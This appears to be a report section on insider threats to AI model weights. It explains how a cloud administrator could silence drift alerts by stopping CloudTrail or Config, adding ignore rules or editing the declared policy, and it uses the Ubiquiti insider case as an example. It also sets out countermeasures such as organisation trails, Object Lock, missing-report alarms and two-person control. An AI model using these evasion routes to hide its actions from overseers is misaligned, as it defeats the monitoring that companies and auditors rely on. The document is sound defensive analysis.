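The compromise can leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

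Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined for the same reason. In a letter on December 4, Byrne accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material but asked to see it in confidence by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

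Permission alerts carry some risk because they would be very useful to a thief who had broken into the evaluator's email. A full alert about `dashboard` would include the bucket's name, the roles that can reach it and perhaps network addresses. If it arrived before anyone had removed the grant, it would also describe an opening that still worked. A year of alerts would show which changes the company's rules catch, and a careful reader could work out which ones they miss.

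These are good reasons not to forward raw alerts, but an outside recipient doesn't need most of the contents. A short notice would do:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Alert number | 37 |
| What happened | Unapproved change to who can read model weights |
| Time of the change | 02:10 |
| Time access ended | 02:31 |
| Explanation accepted by | Not yet accepted |

The company could send the notice once it had removed the access, or after a fixed delay, such as an hour, if it hadn't. The notice would reveal nothing about computing power or training, and almost nothing about the company's defences. The recipient could then read the full log entry on the company's premises, much as embedded assessors already work on site. Numbering the notices consecutively would make a missing one easy to spot. An evaluator with six staff couldn't investigate every alert from a large company, but could follow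 up the handful that concern the weights and remain unexplained after a day.

### Annual audits in Illinois

So far, access at both companies rests on voluntary agreements, but Illinois will legally require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and is the first in any US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

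An annual audit is too slow to serve as an alert, since the half-hour grant to `dashboard` would be long gone. The auditor might not find it in the log either, because CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back only 90 days. About three quarters of the year would be missing unless the company had stored its log files separately.

An auditor reviewing permissions could do more good by checking how the company routes its alerts. The auditor would ask for every alert about the weights in the past year, who received each one, how long they took to respond, and who accepted the explanation. If the person who made the grant sometimes also accepted the explanation for it, a faster tool won't fix the problem.

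## Whether an administrator can silence drift alerts

Moreno could also try to stop the alert about `dashboard` before it reaches anyone. An administrator with full rights over an AWS account can turn off the tools that record changes, limit what they check, hide what they find, or edit the declared policy so that the grant no longer counts as drift. Companies need these functions, and using them normally leaves a record. The company's protection depends on whether the administrator can destroy that record and whether anyone else reads it.

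### The Ubiquiti case

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, an insider with this kind of power, stole data from Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless networking equipment. He was the company's AWS cloud administrator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. Prosecutors call the company only "Company-1", but The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* names Ubiquiti.

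Sharp already had access to the data, so he didn't need an out-of-band grant, but he did change the logs. The indictment, quoted in SecureWorld (2021), alleges that he set certain AWS logs to expire after one day, which would delete evidence of the intrusion. He also renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*).

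| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Sharp buys a VPN subscription, which hides his network address |
| December 10, 2020 | He opens an AWS key with his work credentials and uses it from behind the VPN two minutes later |
| December 21–22, 2020 | He copies about 155 code repositories from the company's GitHub account |
| January 2021 | While on the team repairing the damage, he anonymously demands 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million |
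| January 11, 2021 | Ubiquiti tells its customers about the breach |
| March 24, 2021 | The FBI searches his home |
| March 30–31, 2021 | The share price falls about 20% after he plants false stories about the breach |
| December 1, 2021 | Federal authorities arrest him |
| February 2, 2023 | He pleads guilty to three charges |
| May 10, 2023 | A judge sentences him to six years in prison |

Sharp's home internet connection failed at about 2:16 a.m. on December 22, while he was copying files. About a minute after it came back at 2:54, his computer reconnected to GitHub without the VPN, which exposed his home IP address. Investigators also had records of the VPN purchase through his PayPal account. He told the FBI that someone else must have used the account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing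 Confidential Data*.

An FBI official said that "a simple technical glitch" had ended the scheme, and prosecutors did not mention any alert about the logs. A tool that compared the logs' live settings with their declared ones could have flagged the one-day retention period, if Sharp couldn't turn it off too. His place on the response team was a separate weakness. Companies tend to ask the people who know a system best to investigate it, and those people often have the access needed to commit the theft.

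### Turning off or narrowing the monitoring

AWS notes that its permissions usually have the same names as the calls they allow. The table lists the main ways to stop an alert about the weights bucket.

| How the alert disappears | Permission needed | Where the act leaves a record | Who would see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration recorder stops | `config:StopConfigurationRecorder` | CloudTrail | Anyone with an alert on that call |
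| The recorder covers fewer types of resource | `config:PutConfigurationRecorder` | CloudTrail | Anyone with an alert on that call |
| CloudTrail stops writing log files | `cloudtrail:StopLogging` | CloudTrail's built-in event history | Anyone who searches the history |
| The log files cover fewer events | `cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors` | CloudTrail | Anyone with an alert on that call |
| Someone archives an access analysis finding | `access-analyzer:UpdateFindings` | CloudTrail and the archive | Anyone who opens either |
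| A recipient stops getting messages | `sns:Unsubscribe` | CloudTrail | Anyone with an alert on that call |
| The declared policy now includes the grant | The right to merge code | The repository's history | The reviewer, if there is one |

If nobody sets up an alert on these calls, the people most likely to come across the records are the account's own administrators.

Stopping AWS Config's recorder takes one call. According to AWS's *StopConfigurationRecorder*, the recorder then stops recording changes to the resource types the company had selected. A company might do this to save money or when closing a test account. Elastic's *AWS Configuration Recorder Stopped* is a prebuilt rule that searches CloudTrail every ten minutes for successful calls to stop the recorder and rates them as high severity. If the log entry takes five minutes to arrive, a security team could learn within about 15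 minutes that the recorder had stopped.

Some AWS services create their own recorders, which AWS calls service-linked. AWS's *Stopping the customer managed configuration recorder* explains that customers can't stop these recorders but can delete them, so the company should also set an alert for deletion.

In CloudTrail, a trail is the setting that sends log files to a storage bucket, and each trail has a "Stop logging" button. AWS's *Turning off logging for a trail* says existing files stay in the bucket and delayed entries for earlier events can still arrive. If Moreno added `dashboard` at 2:10 and stopped the trail at 2:12, the entry for that grant could still reach the bucket, but a grant made after the trail stopped would be missing from the log files.

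If the company has one alert route using the log files and another using EventBridge, stopping its only trail would probably silence both, because EventBridge also needs an active trail to receive these calls. The company could keep a second trail under different administrators, at extra cost.

Narrowing the monitoring can be harder to notice than stopping it. For example, companies can exclude KMS events from a trail because a busy encryption key generates so many of them. The trail will keep producing log files, but none of them will show a grant on the key that encrypts the weights. The company should pay for the full log on the account that holds the weights.

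### Ignore lists and suppression rules

Companies need ways to hide alerts because drift tools would otherwise raise too many false alarms. Kubernetes controllers, for example, often update the resources they watch. According to Argo CD, checking an application after every update can use a lot of processing power, so the tool lets administrators list fields to ignore. tfdrift, the severity filter by Bhagvanthakur, reads a similar file of expected changes.

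A dangerous entry in such a file can look much like a harmless one:

| Line in tfdrift's ignore file | What it hides |
|---|---|
| `aws_autoscaling_group.*.desired_capacity` | Changes to the number of machines in a group that grows and shrinks automatically |
| `aws_iam_role_policy.*.policy` | Changes to what any role's inline policy allows |

Bhagvanthakur gives the first line as an example of expected drift. With the second line in the file, Moreno could expand a Terraform-managed inline policy without causing an alert, because tfdrift removes ignored changes before it rates the rest.

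Argo CD logs each change it skips, but only at the debug level, a detailed setting meant for troubleshooting. A company that leaves debug logging off won't have a record of the changes its ignore rules hid. It is safer to have the tool record every difference and apply the ignore rules only to alerts, so an investigator can find the change later.

Deciding who may add an exception is harder. The engineers who run a system know which changes are noise, and if they had to wait days for approval, they might start ignoring the alerts. But some of these engineers are the administrators the alerts are meant to catch. A reasonable compromise is to let the engineers add exceptions for fields that can't affect access, such as the number of machines, and require approval from outside the team for anything else. A short program can enforce this by rejecting patterns that match identity policies, bucket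 policies or encryption keys.

Terraform has a setting for the same purpose, `ignore_changes`. Engineers write it into the code, so it goes through the same review as the permissions. Argo CD's system-wide rules are in a settings file in the cluster, so the company should keep that file in Git as well and restrict who can edit the live copy.

Companies also have to decide whether exceptions should expire. An exception for the number of machines can be permanent because it will remain harmless. But an exception that names a person or role depends on circumstances that can change, as the former Qubole customers found. Companies could make such exceptions lapse after 30 days unless a colleague renews them.

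When people have to renew exceptions all the time, they stop reading them. With 40 exceptions on a 30-day limit, a team would renew about two every working day. An account that holds only the weights should need very few exceptions, so a short limit is practical there. A company with thousands of resources might apply the limit only to exceptions about access.

### Changing the declared policy to match

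Moreno could instead leave all the monitoring running and add `dashboard` to the declared policy. Terraform would then find no drift. The rule that compares actual readers with a fixed list would find none either if Moreno could add `dashboard` to that list too.

The repository's history would contain the change, its author and any approval. If the company requires a second person to approve changes, Moreno would have to persuade or deceive a reviewer. But repository administrators can often switch off that requirement or merge without approval. SecureWorld reports that Sharp had the highest level of rights in Ubiquiti's GitHub account as well as administrator rights in AWS. A person with both can change the access grant in AWS and the policy document that is supposed to forbid it.

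The company can prevent this by having different people administer the repository and the cloud account. It could also give an auditor a separate copy of the list of approved readers. The auditor doesn't need to understand Terraform to notice that a list of three names now has four.

### Denials that cover the whole organisation

Companies can also forbid administrators from changing the monitoring. Control AU-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of controls, requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen people when they detect any of these. Its definition of audit information includes log settings, so it covers a one-day expiry like the one Sharp set.

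An enhancement to the basic control, AU-9(4), adds that organisations should give authority over the logs to only some of their privileged users. NIST reasons that a privileged user whose activity is logged might inhibit the logging or modify the records. NIST includes the enhancement in its recommended sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a moderate or high impact, according to CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*.

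On AWS, the main way to enforce such a limit is a service control policy, which caps permissions across an account. The company could write one that denies everyone in the weights account permission to stop or edit the recorder or a trail. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* says these policies restrict even an account's root user.

However, AWS states that these policies have no effect on users or roles in the organisation's management account, so the weights should never be in that account. An administrator there can also remove the denial from any other account. AWS warns that turning off this type of policy detaches every such policy in the organisation, and turning it back on doesn't reattach them. Someone has to reattach them by hand, so the company should keep a list of where each policy should be attached.

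The denials have other gaps. They don't affect service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work. They also don't restrict identities from accounts outside the organisation, which a bucket policy might give access. And many companies exempt an emergency role so that someone can fix a broken logging system. Those companies should watch the emergency role's trust policy as closely as the bucket's policy.

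AWS is testing an arrangement that could close the largest gap. In a new service available to a limited number of customers, AWS manages the organisation-wide policies, and customers can't change them. One policy blocks attempts to close an account or remove it from the organisation's control. These policies protect AWS's default settings and don't cover a company's drift alerts. But if AWS protected a customer's chosen logging rules in the same way, no administrator at the company could remove them without AWS's help.

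### Keeping log files out of reach

AWS recommends that companies send their log files to a separate account that only a few trusted administrators can access. AU-9(2) calls for storing audit records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who takes over one system doesn't automatically control its logs.

A company can set this up for all its accounts at once with an organisation trail. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* explains that users in ordinary member accounts, such as Moreno, can see this trail but can't delete it, turn its logging on or off, or change which events it records.

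According to AWS's *Organization delegated administrator*, the management account can update and delete the trail, and so can up to three other accounts that it appoints. Administrators of as many as four accounts could therefore stop the logs. Service control policies apply to the appointed accounts, so the company can use them to deny those accounts the right to stop or delete the trail, leaving only the management account with that right.

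An organisation trail can exist without delivering log files. AWS creates the trail in a member account even if a mistake prevents delivery, such as a faulty policy on the log bucket or missing permission to use an encryption key. Someone who can edit the bucket's policy might therefore stop delivery without changing the trail.

The administrators of the log account can still delete files unless the company adds other protections. AWS offers three:

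- Integrity validation uses digital signatures to reveal whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file. It can also confirm that CloudTrail delivered no files in a given period. It doesn't prevent deletion, and someone has to run the check.
- MFA delete requires an extra authentication step to delete a stored version of a file permanently. If one person holds the account's password and another holds the authentication device, it works as two-party control. AWS doesn't allow automatic expiry rules on a bucket with MFA delete, so nobody could set its logs to expire after a day without first turning MFA delete off.
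- Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting a file until a chosen date.

The strength of Object Lock depends on its mode. In governance mode, anyone with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can delete a locked file early. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* says that the web console includes a bypass request by default, so an administrator with that permission could delete the file as if it weren't locked. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete the file or shorten its lock. The only way to delete the file before the lock expires is to delete the AWS account.

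Governance mode exists because mistakes in compliance mode are expensive. A company that locks the wrong files for ten years will pay to store them for ten years. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first. Compliance mode is the better choice for the weights account's logs because they are small and valuable.

The lock applies to one version of a file. A simple delete request still appears to succeed, because the storage service adds a marker that hides the file and keeps the locked version. An investigator who finds the log folder empty should therefore look for earlier versions before concluding that the logs are gone.

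NIST control AU-9(1) calls for hardware that can write each record only once, such as a recordable disc. Media whose write protection can be switched on and off don't count. Object Lock in compliance mode may not strictly meet this definition, because AWS describes a storage setting, not write-once hardware. This hardly matters for most companies, because their own administrators can't override the lock.

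A storage lock protects only the log entries that reach storage. If the management account's administrator stops the trail before making a grant, the old files will remain intact, but no new file will record the grant.

### Logs that customers can't turn off

Both AWS and Google Cloud keep some records whatever their customers do. On AWS, these are in CloudTrail's event history. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, it is on by default, nobody can alter it, and it covers the past 90 days. Changes to a trail don't affect it, and customers can't exclude KMS events from it. If Moreno stopped the trail and then granted `dashboard` access, the event history would contain both calls.

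The history is much less convenient to use than the log files. A search covers only one account in one region and can filter only by time and one other attribute. The history also omits data events, which include downloads from a storage bucket, so it would show the grant to `dashboard` but not whether anyone copied the weights.

The 90-day limit can also be too short. The FBI searched Sharp's home 104 days after he first used the AWS key from behind the VPN. Under the current limit, the built-in record of that day would have expired two weeks before the search. Ubiquiti knew about the breach by early January, early enough to download the history, but someone other than Sharp would have had to think of doing so.

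Google Cloud has a similar log, called Admin Activity, for changes to settings, including permissions. Its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says customers can't configure, exclude or disable this log, even by turning off the logging service's interface. The log includes changes to a storage bucket's access policy, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*.

According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*, however, records of who read the files are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a database for large-scale analysis. A company that keeps model weights on Google Cloud has to turn them on for the bucket, and an administrator with the right permission can turn them off. With them off, the company would still know about the grant but could not tell from the audit logs what the recipient had downloaded.

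These permanent logs make it very hard for a company's own administrator to erase the evidence of a grant. They don't alert anyone by themselves, but a company can have an outside program read them every few minutes. The program needs an account with permission to read the logs, and Moreno might be able to remove that permission, so the program should raise an alert whenever its request is refused.

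### An alarm for missing reports

A missing-report alarm goes off when an expected message fails to arrive, so an administrator can't defeat it just by switching off the monitoring. The alarm has to run somewhere the administrator can't control, such as a system that belongs to the auditor.

For CloudTrail, it could work as follows:

1. Every five minutes, the auditor's system makes a harmless call in the weights account that contains a new random number.
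2. It waits for a log entry with that number.
3. If the entry hasn't arrived after ten minutes, it alerts the auditor and the on-call security engineer.

If someone stopped the log files at 2:00, the next call would come by 2:05 and the alarm would go off by 2:15. The random number makes it harder to fool the system with a copy of an old log entry.

The alarm shouldn't cause much extra work. In Cox's measurements for Tracebit, fewer than 1 in 3,000 CloudTrail entries took longer than ten minutes to arrive. A call every five minutes produces 288 entries a day, so late entries would cause at most about one false alarm every ten days, if the delays are similar.

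AWS Config needs a different test. AWS says Config delivers a file of changes every six hours for each type of resource it records, but sends none if nothing changed, so a missing file is normal in a quiet account. The company can ensure that files are due by changing a label on a test bucket, a test role and a test key during each six-hour period. If the files for buckets and keys then arrive but the one for roles doesn't, someone may have taken roles off the recorder's list.

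A separate NIST control, AU-5, requires an organisation to alert designated people within a set time if its audit logging fails. One enhancement calls for a backup means of logging. NIST says the backup may provide only some of the main log's functions, since it may be needed only until the main log is repaired. CloudTrail's event history fits that description well.

Another enhancement, AU-5(4), has the system shut down or run with reduced functions when logging fails, unless backup logging is available. For the weights, this could mean blocking every reader except `trainer` until the log entries return. Engineers would lose access during an ordinary logging fault, but an administrator would gain much less from causing one. The block should come from outside the weights account, or the same administrator could remove it.

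The missing-report alarm detects total silence much better than a narrow exception. If someone who controls the suppression rules closed all alerts about `dashboard`, the random numbers would keep arriving and test grants to `test-reader` would still raise alerts, so everything would seem to work. To catch this, the auditor's system also has to fetch the current ignore lists, suppression rules and recipients and compare them with approved copies.

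The alarm can also break, so once a month the auditor could skip a report on purpose to check whether the right people get a call.

### How many people would have to collude

A company can judge each of these arrangements by the smallest number of people who could together grant access and hide it from everyone else. The table covers the case where different people administer the weights account, the log account and the management account, and each uses only their own credentials.

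| Arrangement | Who could still defeat it | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring is in the weights account | That account's administrator | 1 |
| A service control policy forbids turning the monitoring off | The management account's administrator, by removing the policy | 2, or 1 if this person can also change permissions in the weights account |
| Alerts come only from a periodic search of log files in a separate account, without a lock | The log account's administrator, by deleting files before the search, with the weights account's administrator | 2 |
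| The same files, locked in compliance mode | The management account's administrator, by stopping new files | 2, or 1 if this person can also change permissions in the weights account |
| An outsider regularly reads the provider's permanent log | The outsider, by ignoring what it shows, with whoever makes the grant | 2 |
| An outside alarm watches for missing reports | The alarm's recipient, with the people needed to stop the reports | One more than without the alarm |
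| Two people must approve every suppression rule | Both approvers, if one of them can also make the grant | 2 |

AWS normally gives the management account a role with full administrator rights in each member account it creates. Unless the company removes or restricts that role, the management account's administrator, acting alone, could remove the denial, stop the trail and grant `dashboard` access. If signing in to the management account required two people, both would have to cooperate. Adding an outside alarm with an independent recipient would raise the number of people needed to three.

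These numbers refer to people, not accounts. If one engineer administers all three accounts, separating them adds no protection. This happens easily at a young company, where the person who set up the cloud may still have every password. Companies can also lose the separation gradually, as engineers cover for colleagues on leave and keep the extra rights afterwards.

In AU-9(5), NIST asks organisations to require two people's approval to move or delete chosen audit records, and suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for Moreno to rely on a friend as the other approver. It also gives more people approval rights over time, so the company has to remove each person's rights when their turn ends.

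One person can also act as several by using other people's credentials. According to the indictment, the AWS key that Sharp used could give access to other credentials in Ubiquiti's systems. If Moreno can read the log account administrator's passwords from a shared store, Moreno can do alone what was meant to require two people. Giving each administrator a physical security key makes this much harder, because Moreno can't copy the key from a server.
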